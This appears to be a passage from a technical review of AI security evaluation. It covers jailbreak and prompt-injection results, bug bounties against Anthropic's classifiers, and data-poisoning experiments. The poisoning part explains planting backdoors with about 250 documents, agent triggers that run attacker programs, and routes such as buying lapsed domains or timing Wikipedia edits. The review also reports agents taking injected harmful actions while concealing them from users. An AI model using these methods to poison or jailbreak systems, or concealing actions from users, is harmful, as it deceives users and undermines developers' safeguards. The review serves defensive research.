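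Testing of defences is still weak. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, and its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 0% of the time in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack that succeeded against it 46.2% of the time on average. They then built a replacement defence, and the best attack they could devise against it succeeded 7% of the time. Because they designed both the defence and the attack, other researchers need to confirm the 7% figure, as outsiders have broken image defences that had passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

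Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the program succeeded on 69%. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of one program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

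### How success grows with attempts

Suppose a tester tries each goal once and succeeds on 1% of them. The model may be evenly weak, with a 1% chance of failure on every attempt at every goal. Or it may have a few fixed holes, so that 1% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do. If the attempts are independent, the expected share of goals achieved within k attempts is

the average over all goals i of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

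where pᵢ is the chance of success per attempt on goal i. After 100 attempts per goal, the attacker has achieved 63% of the goals against the evenly weak model (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and still only 1% against the model with fixed holes. If half the goals have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half are impossible, the figure is 43%. All three models look the same in a test with one attempt per goal, and only repeated attempts on the same goals can tell them apart.

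In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues have the model always choose its most likely next word or word fragment, so resending a failed prompt always gets the same response. Chatbots in ordinary use usually choose with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may work when sent again.

Repeated attempts also magnify judging errors. If a model never does what the attacker wants, but a judge wrongly marks 2% of its responses as successes, independently each time, then a tester who makes 100 attempts per goal and needs only one marked success to count the goal as achieved would report about 87% of goals achieved. Attack programs make this worse because they search for whatever raises their score. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the program got high scores by exploiting the model's tendency to repeat text, which showed little about the defence. For this reason, they checked their successful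 attacks by hand.

Real attempts are rarely independent, since an attacker learns from failures. Against GPT-5 Mini, half of the successful searches needed no more than about 58 queries. If every query had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 1.2%, and almost every goal would have been reached within 800 queries. A quarter were not, so either some goals were much harder than others or some searches got stuck. Nasr and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because results varied a lot between runs and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. They therefore expect, but haven't shown, that several parallel searches would achieve a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

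The human contest shows the same effect. In the challenges against GPT-5 Mini without an added defence, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions succeeded, but participants beat every challenge in the contest. An operator who saw only those percentages might therefore underestimate the risk.

The right cap on attempts depends on the threat model. A company that runs a chatbot can suspend an account after a few dozen suspicious prompts, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can try a million times. Account suspension is a safeguard outside the model, so a test of intrinsic security should report attack success at several caps and let readers pick the relevant one.

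### One prompt or a conversation

Attackers can also spend their attempts within one conversation, rephrasing a refused request or approaching it gradually. HarmBench doesn't cover this, because each test is one prompt and one response. In May 2026, researchers at the networking company Cisco published a comparison of both kinds of attack on 15 closed models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, used 30,090 single prompts, or 2,006 per model, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks spread over 1,456 conversations. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations:

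| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% |

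The models' rankings differ considerably between single prompts and multi-turn conversations. Nova 2 Lite was the fourth-weakest of the 15 models against single prompts but the strongest in conversations. Judged only on single prompts, GPT-5.4 would also seem about as secure as Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

The Amazon results suggest that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker allowed a whole conversation can stop after one prompt, so with the same goals and opening prompts, conversations should succeed at least as often as single prompts. For Nova 2 Lite, their success rate was 26 points lower. The prompts may have differed in difficulty, or the counting method may explain the result, because Conley and Chang counted successes per attack and each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average.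 In either case, the difference between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns.

Small differences in attack success rate are weak evidence that one model is more secure than another. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, which gives a margin of error of around 3 points for the lower rates, and probably more because attacks in the same conversation aren't independent. Six of the 15 models had rates between 11% and 14% and can't be reliably ranked against each other. The large differences are harder to dismiss because they appeared with every type of attack. Conley and Chang grouped the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, such as role play and gradual escalation. The average success rate varied only from 20% to 30% between strategies, while the gap between the strongest and weakest model was at least 79 points within each one.

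The study comes close to measuring intrinsic security because Conley and Chang tested base models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. But they accessed the models through the makers' own services, where an outside tester can't easily rule out that the maker screens requests. The figures also don't apply to the newer flagship models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

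Cisco has a commercial interest in the study's findings. Its summary concludes that security has to move outside the model, and says the findings are meant to inform products it sells, such as Cisco AI Defense. The researchers chose the prompts partly for their high success rates and took the judgements of success from Cisco's own earlier labelling. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, especially to check the absolute rates. The comparison between models is less affected, because Cisco put them all through the same test. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang also gave some weight to the model's own resistance, saying that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it and that the base model sets the floor for any product built on it.

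### Does size help?

Mazeika and colleagues tested six families of language models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found no link within families between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks. Attack success rates differed a lot between families. The researchers concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size, though they compared existing models and didn't vary the training themselves.

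In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size more systematically. They turned open models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers for simple tasks such as spotting spam. The models ranged from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Each attack added a short string to the end of the text. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly without it, so ordinary errors did not count as vulnerability to attack.

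Larger models were sometimes harder to attack. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller. Size made no difference in a task comparing the lengths of two words.

The pattern was much clearer for the Qwen models that had already had safety training. When Howe and colleagues asked these models harmful questions, larger models kept refusing under attack more often. They suspect that large models benefit more from safety training. Their other experiments support this, because large models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust through adversarial training. The training still took more computation for large models, since they use more to process each example.

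Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation the attacker and the developer used. The success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, even against adversarially trained models. At every model size they tested, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacking large models would eventually take more computation than defending them. That prediction extrapolates from small classifiers and one type of attack, so I wouldn't rely on it much for a frontier chatbot.

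### Does reasoning time help?

Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they respond, and developers can adjust how much they do. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer, without adversarial training for the tasks. In some important cases, however, more reasoning didn't help.

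Grok 4.1 Fast fits this result. In tests by Conley and Chang, turning on its reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to a still substantial 43.47%. They describe the two versions as the same model with one setting changed, which makes this the cleanest comparison in their study, but it covers only one model from one company.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only if the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, more of it consistently made the models less robust. They add that hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because an attacker may be able to extract it or exploit a model that calls tools while it reasons.

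The human contest run by Nasr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent, with and without reasoning, in five scenarios with no added defence. With reasoning, the share of successful submissions was higher in three scenarios (in one it rose from 2.9% to 12.8%) and lower in two (in one it fell from 28.8% to 10.7%). Participants could watch the agent's reasoning as it worked, which is the condition Wu and colleagues warn about. The shares also depend on who took part, so they don't show that reasoning made the agent weaker, but they suggest that the benefit seen on Grok may not extend to agents under prompt injection.

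*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that such mixed results arise because extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training increases this resemblance, so if the hypothesis is right, extra reasoning should help most in models that are already robust, and it can't replace safety training.

### What safety training achieves

MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with additional training against prompt injection, so comparing the two models directly tests the effect of that training. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the training lowered the success rate of the fixed attack from 35% to 5%. Against the adaptive search, it lowered the rate only from 100% to 96%, although the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. The training may have prevented so few adaptive attacks partly because it used standard injection templates in a setting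 without tools.

Mazeika and colleagues got better results by updating the attacks during training, as adversarial training for images does. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of attack prompts and strengthens them against the current model before each training step. A strong white-box attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against a small model trained this way, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, previously among the most robust models. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of general ability, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the training.

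R2D2 improved resistance to every attack in the study, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training. Some of these use a second language model to write and revise the prompts, which makes them closer to the adaptive searches that later broke most of the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues didn't re-test R2D2, so its resistance to those searches is unknown.

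## Human attackers: contests, bounties and expert testing

Developers and governments still pay people to attack AI systems, even though attack programs have improved a great deal. A program usually searches with one method, while a person who gets nowhere can switch methods, combine ideas from several failures, or look for a flaw in a part of the system that nobody thought to test. This may partly explain why people did better than the search program in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. Human testing can also show how many hours someone needed to break the system, a figure that automated tests seldom report.

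### Two public contests on AI agents

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security contests, held a contest to attack AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models. Each of the 44 simulated scenarios had tools, rules and something the agent must not do, such as showing one patient another's medical records. Participants could attack as the agent's user or by planting text in material the agent would read. Software judged the attempts, and government experts ruled on appeals.

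More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4% of the total, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Zou and colleagues report a higher overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which can presumably contain several attempts. By that measure, planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

Gray Swan followed this with a contest devoted to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published results cover 37 of the 41 scenarios. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13, though they made more attempts on Gemini (about 19,600, compared with 12,000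 on Claude).

The fall from 27.1% to 3.2% does not show progress, because the later figure counts attempts instead of sessions and the two contests used different models and scenarios. The prompt-injection contest also had stricter rules. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it in its final message. Users may care more about how often the agent takes the harmful action, whether or not it reveals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 met them in about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

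Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would often have to guess both. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a more skilled group could have achieved higher rates.

The prompt-injection contest is now held repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders who find prompt-injection flaws in agents as companies deploy them. Reflection is one of the sponsors.

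### Attacks that carry over to other models

In both contests, attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks on weak models seldom worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks originally developed against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a robust model with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore overstate its robustness.

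Zou and colleagues built a similar collection of 4,700 attacks and tried it on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attempt per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after 10 to 100 attempts. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so nobody had developed any of these attacks against them.

Some attacks needed only small changes to work almost anywhere. In the prompt-injection contest, one participant used a single template to achieve 63 successes across 21 scenarios and 9 models. Such reuse can raise the success rates, because Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but participants could slightly reword a template that worked and score again. The number of successes rose at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, which could mean that people kept finding new weaknesses or that they kept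 reusing old ones.

Larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, which they describe as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly more robust, and that newer models had improved little. More reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. In data from the same contest, models' scores on a test of difficult science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

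Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of almost the same size between science scores and attack success (r = −0.31). But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so their data can't rule out a fairly strong link. There were also signs of progress within model families. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the smaller models Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). In the re-run, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because some of the attacks came from people who had targeted it, but its rate would still be at least 36% without those attacks. The developer's training seems to matter more than general ability, as Mazeika and colleagues also concluded from automated tests.

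### Expert testing measured in hours

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a system to answer most of the forbidden requests in some area. They count a jailbreak only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

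The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes, while breaking the later one took more than 7 hours. The UK government announced this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That wording suggests successive versions of one product, but the institute names neither system and doesn't say they came from the same company.

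The result shows that at least one developer had made a system that took an expert most of a working day to break, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The expert in the 10-minute test found and applied a weakness that was already public, so that time partly reflects how well known the weakness was, whereas the later system required the expert to develop a new attack.

Chance also strongly affects a comparison of two searches. If two systems were equally hard to break, and a tester had the same small chance of success in every minute, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about 5% of pairs. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for a 42-fold difference, but if the chance of success on each system is constant over time, the true ratio of average times could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Repeating the test with several experts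 on each system would narrow this range considerably.

The extra hours also cannot be credited to the model itself, because the institute tested whole systems. It attributes recent progress to several layers of protection, including safety training, separate programs that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It found much less progress outside biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who works at the institute, reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch off the monitoring and cheaply train away the refusals.

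In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. According to The Decoder, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI supplied the requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before this update. It also can't be directly compared with the earlier seven hours, because the two tests used requests from different fields.

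### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests of its own safeguard show more clearly how much resistance to attack can come from outside the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two filters to a Claude model, one to screen what users write and another to stop harmful answers while the model is producing them. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

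Sharma and colleagues then ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine showed it answering more than six at that level.

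This version was too strict for ordinary use. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, and a filter that blocks so much harmless material will block many attacks as well.

Sharma and colleagues separated the effects of safety training and the filters by replaying a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different set-ups. The attack success rate was 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the input filter lowered the rate to 2%, and using both filters lowered it to 0.5%. Safety training is part of the model and so counts towards intrinsic security, but here it accounted for only 2 points of the 15.5-point reduction. The comparison may understate its effect, because participants had little reason to send blunt requests they expected the model to refuse.

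An automated test of an improved version of the filters gave a similar result. Sharma and colleagues used only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. The safety-trained model stopped 14% of these attacks on its own and more than 95% with the filters. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Both experiments used 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later models may stop more attacks without filters.

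In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic has since rebuilt the filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first found weaknesses in the 2025 design, which checked questions and answers separately. Their replacement checks each answer together with the question. To save compute, the final version first applies a probe, a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter. The probe is still an outside safeguard, because Anthropic could remove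 it without changing the model.

In the table, a serious break is an attack that gets at least six of eight questions answered with half the detail of an unprotected model, and a universal break gets all eight:

| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious breaks | Universal breaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
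| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is very large, but the improvement in security is harder to establish from so few breaks. At the rate found for the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rows also differ in more than the filters, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two versions, and the versions guarded different Claude models. They doubt that the difference in models affects the comparison between the first two rows much, because the earlier work had found that the filters mostly determine how robust the whole system is. If that is right, the table contains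 very little information about the models' intrinsic security.

### What it means when nobody finds a break

Testers of the final version spent an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A simple calculation gives an idea of what such a result is worth. If testers find breaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of finding none in N hours is

e^(−λN)

This probability falls to 5% when λN is about 3. N hours without a break therefore give 95% confidence that a break takes at least N/3 hours on average. This lower bound is about 580 hours for the final version. For the 4,720 hours of the bounty run by Sharma and colleagues, it is about 1,600 hours, or 1,100 if the true total was at the bottom of the estimated range.

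The calculation counts every hour equally, no matter who works it. In the bounty run by Sharma and colleagues, the 183 active participants worked an average of 26 hours each. The universal jailbreak against the second version in the table took 100 hours to find, by the tester's own account. If most of that time goes into learning how a defence behaves, a hundred people could each give up after 26 hours without success. Their combined 2,600 hours would look like strong evidence of security, even though one person could break the system in 100 hours.

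Tests of the third version show how much the choice of testers matters. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty set a lower limit on the effort people like its participants would need, but that limit didn't apply to better-equipped experts.

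Pay influences who takes part and how long they continue. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. A specialist who could earn far more elsewhere had little financial reason to join. An answer qualified for the reward once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants earned nothing more by improving it. Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000 and added a bonus for more detailed answers. Contests that reward the number of successes, as the first of the two agent contests partly did, encourage people to repeat what works instead of spending weeks on the hardest target.

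Testers may also know more or less than a real attacker. Anthropic described the design of the filters to its bounty participants and told them which answers had passed. In the public demonstration an automatic grader gave immediate feedback, whereas a criminal with no scientific training might have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the demonstration, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses. These conditions made the attacks easier, so failure to break the system is somewhat stronger evidence of its security.

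The scoring rules also matter. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grader, which gave high marks to long answers that were often less useful than they appeared. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let part of an answer through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the filters. That is reasonable in a study of filter design, but an assessment of the whole system should include the error, because an attacker would have got the same text whatever the cause.

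The length of a test can determine its result. If Anthropic had run its public demonstration for five days instead of seven, it would have reported that hundreds of people had failed to get through all eight questions. The prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, may also have contributed to the late successes. Participants had probably learned from their earlier failures too. If so, the chance of a break was rising, and the formula, which assumes a constant rate, would make the system look more secure than it was.

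## Experiments on training data

McGraw and colleagues called data the most important aspect of securing a machine-learning system. Contests and attack programs can't test this claim well, because they start from finished systems that differ in data, algorithm and safeguards at once. A better test is to train otherwise similar models on different data.

Researchers first have to separate the properties that "data quality" covers, since a dataset can be good in one and bad in another. These properties are the number of examples, their variety, the correctness of their labels, their provenance (where they came from and who could have changed them), and the absence of material that an attacker planted or could exploit. For example, a large, varied and correctly labelled collection from the web may contain examples that plant a backdoor in the model.

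### Amount, variety and labels

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, searched more than 4,000 papers and found 77 on how training data affect resistance to adversarial examples. They report that a robust model needs more training examples than a merely accurate one, and that the number needed rises with the number of values in each input. This agrees with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, and the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues have since supported it for image classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the quality of artificial images matters as well as their number.

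More varied training data can make a classifier either more or less secure. Adversarial examples are more common in regions with few training examples, and classes that lie far apart are harder to confuse. Spreading a fixed number of photographs over more kinds of scene could therefore make a classifier easier to attack. However, Xiong and colleagues advise including images with both fine and coarse detail, because a classifier trained on a narrow range can develop a bias that attackers exploit.

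Wrong labels reduce robust accuracy. A model that memorises a mislabelled picture of a cat presumably misclassifies similar pictures too, so an attacker can cause an error with a smaller change to a picture. More detailed labels, such as "cat" and "dog" instead of "animal", can help because the examples within each class then have more in common.

Most of the 77 papers tested only images and studied one property at a time, which makes their advice hard to apply because the properties interact. For instance, reducing the number of values in each input should help, but it may also remove the features that distinguish two classes. Xiong and colleagues also left out data poisoning, so their survey doesn't cover provenance or planted material, the subjects of much of the important evidence since 2023.

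### A constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier experiments on poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are safer, because even a small share of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The main runs used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, so larger models were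 also trained on more clean text.

The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was supposed to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack didn't work.

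The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The last column below is a calculation of how many documents the attacker would have needed if success depended on the share of poisoned text, taking the smallest model as the baseline:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
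| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

In every row, 250 documents were enough. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data, the share used in earlier experiments, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the required number is constant, a larger dataset is easier to poison because it draws on more sources where an attacker could plant the 250 documents.

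The test used only three document counts, so the number of poisoned documents required could have grown with model size from just over 100 to 250 without the researchers noticing. The point in training at which the backdoor appeared gives finer evidence of how many a model needed, because the poisoned documents were spread randomly through training. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at a similar point in models of all sizes.

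Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

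One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model a different response to it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a separate fine-tuning experiment in which a backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 15 in a 7-billion-parameter one.

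Souly and colleagues list several limits. They tested simple behaviours, and a complex one might need more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Whether poison survives later training

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both a more complex behaviour and the later stages. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each and then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer, using only clean data for this second step. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that the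 attacker had to place in material the agent would read. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the finished agents ran the attacker's command this often:

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a figure of 92.7% means that the average success rate of a single attempt could be anywhere from 8% to 93%. Even 8% would be serious for an agent that handles hundreds of such requests.

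Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so they couldn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same as the dataset grows. They also tried a much smaller dose on the largest model, with 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more poisoned text than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and a dose twenty times larger did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so chance clearly affects these low figures. The behaviour may have been harder to teach than gibberish, or the clean training may have removed most of it, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

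*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that size had the opposite effect on a different kind of poison, which used no trigger and consisted of text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. At a dose of 0.1%, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean conversations, the poisoned model preferred it 54.0% of the time and the clean model 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after the clean training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

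The type of poison may explain the disagreement. Training on clean conversations may weaken a general preference, which affects answers to everyday questions, while leaving intact a rule that applies only when a rare trigger appears. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poison depends on both model size and how far training has progressed. For now, a developer can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor, or that a larger model will resist one better.

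### Getting documents into a training set

All of these experiments assume that the attacker can place documents in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether someone could do this, and at what cost. The makers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. If the owner of a domain on the list lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and put different pictures there.

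Carlini and colleagues checked which web addresses were for sale in 2022. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 pictures) or of COYO-700M (roughly 70,000). For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their addresses had lapsed. Earlier research had shown that 0.01% can be enough for some attacks, though it assumed that the attacker could also change the captions.

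Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that it publishes copies of all its articles on a predictable schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a copy is taken remains in that copy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

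Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the integrity checks they recommended. The maintainer publishes a short code, called a hash, computed from each file's contents, and the user's software rejects any file that no longer matches its hash. The researchers also added this check to the most popular download program and told Wikipedia about the problem with its copies. The check rejects even pictures that a website has only resized or compressed, and it can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer first listed it.

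An attacker might not need to buy anything. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in website comments would reach a language model's training data. They didn't post anything on real websites, and instead inserted their text into stored copies of web pages and ran those through a published filtering process. About 3.4% of pages had comments. On those pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these gives

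0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 random pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The attacker might need to try more pages, since many websites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. The target of 250 is also doubtful. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments contain far less poisoned text.

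### False medical information

Poison can also consist of false statements that need no trigger. Alber and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8% when 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens.

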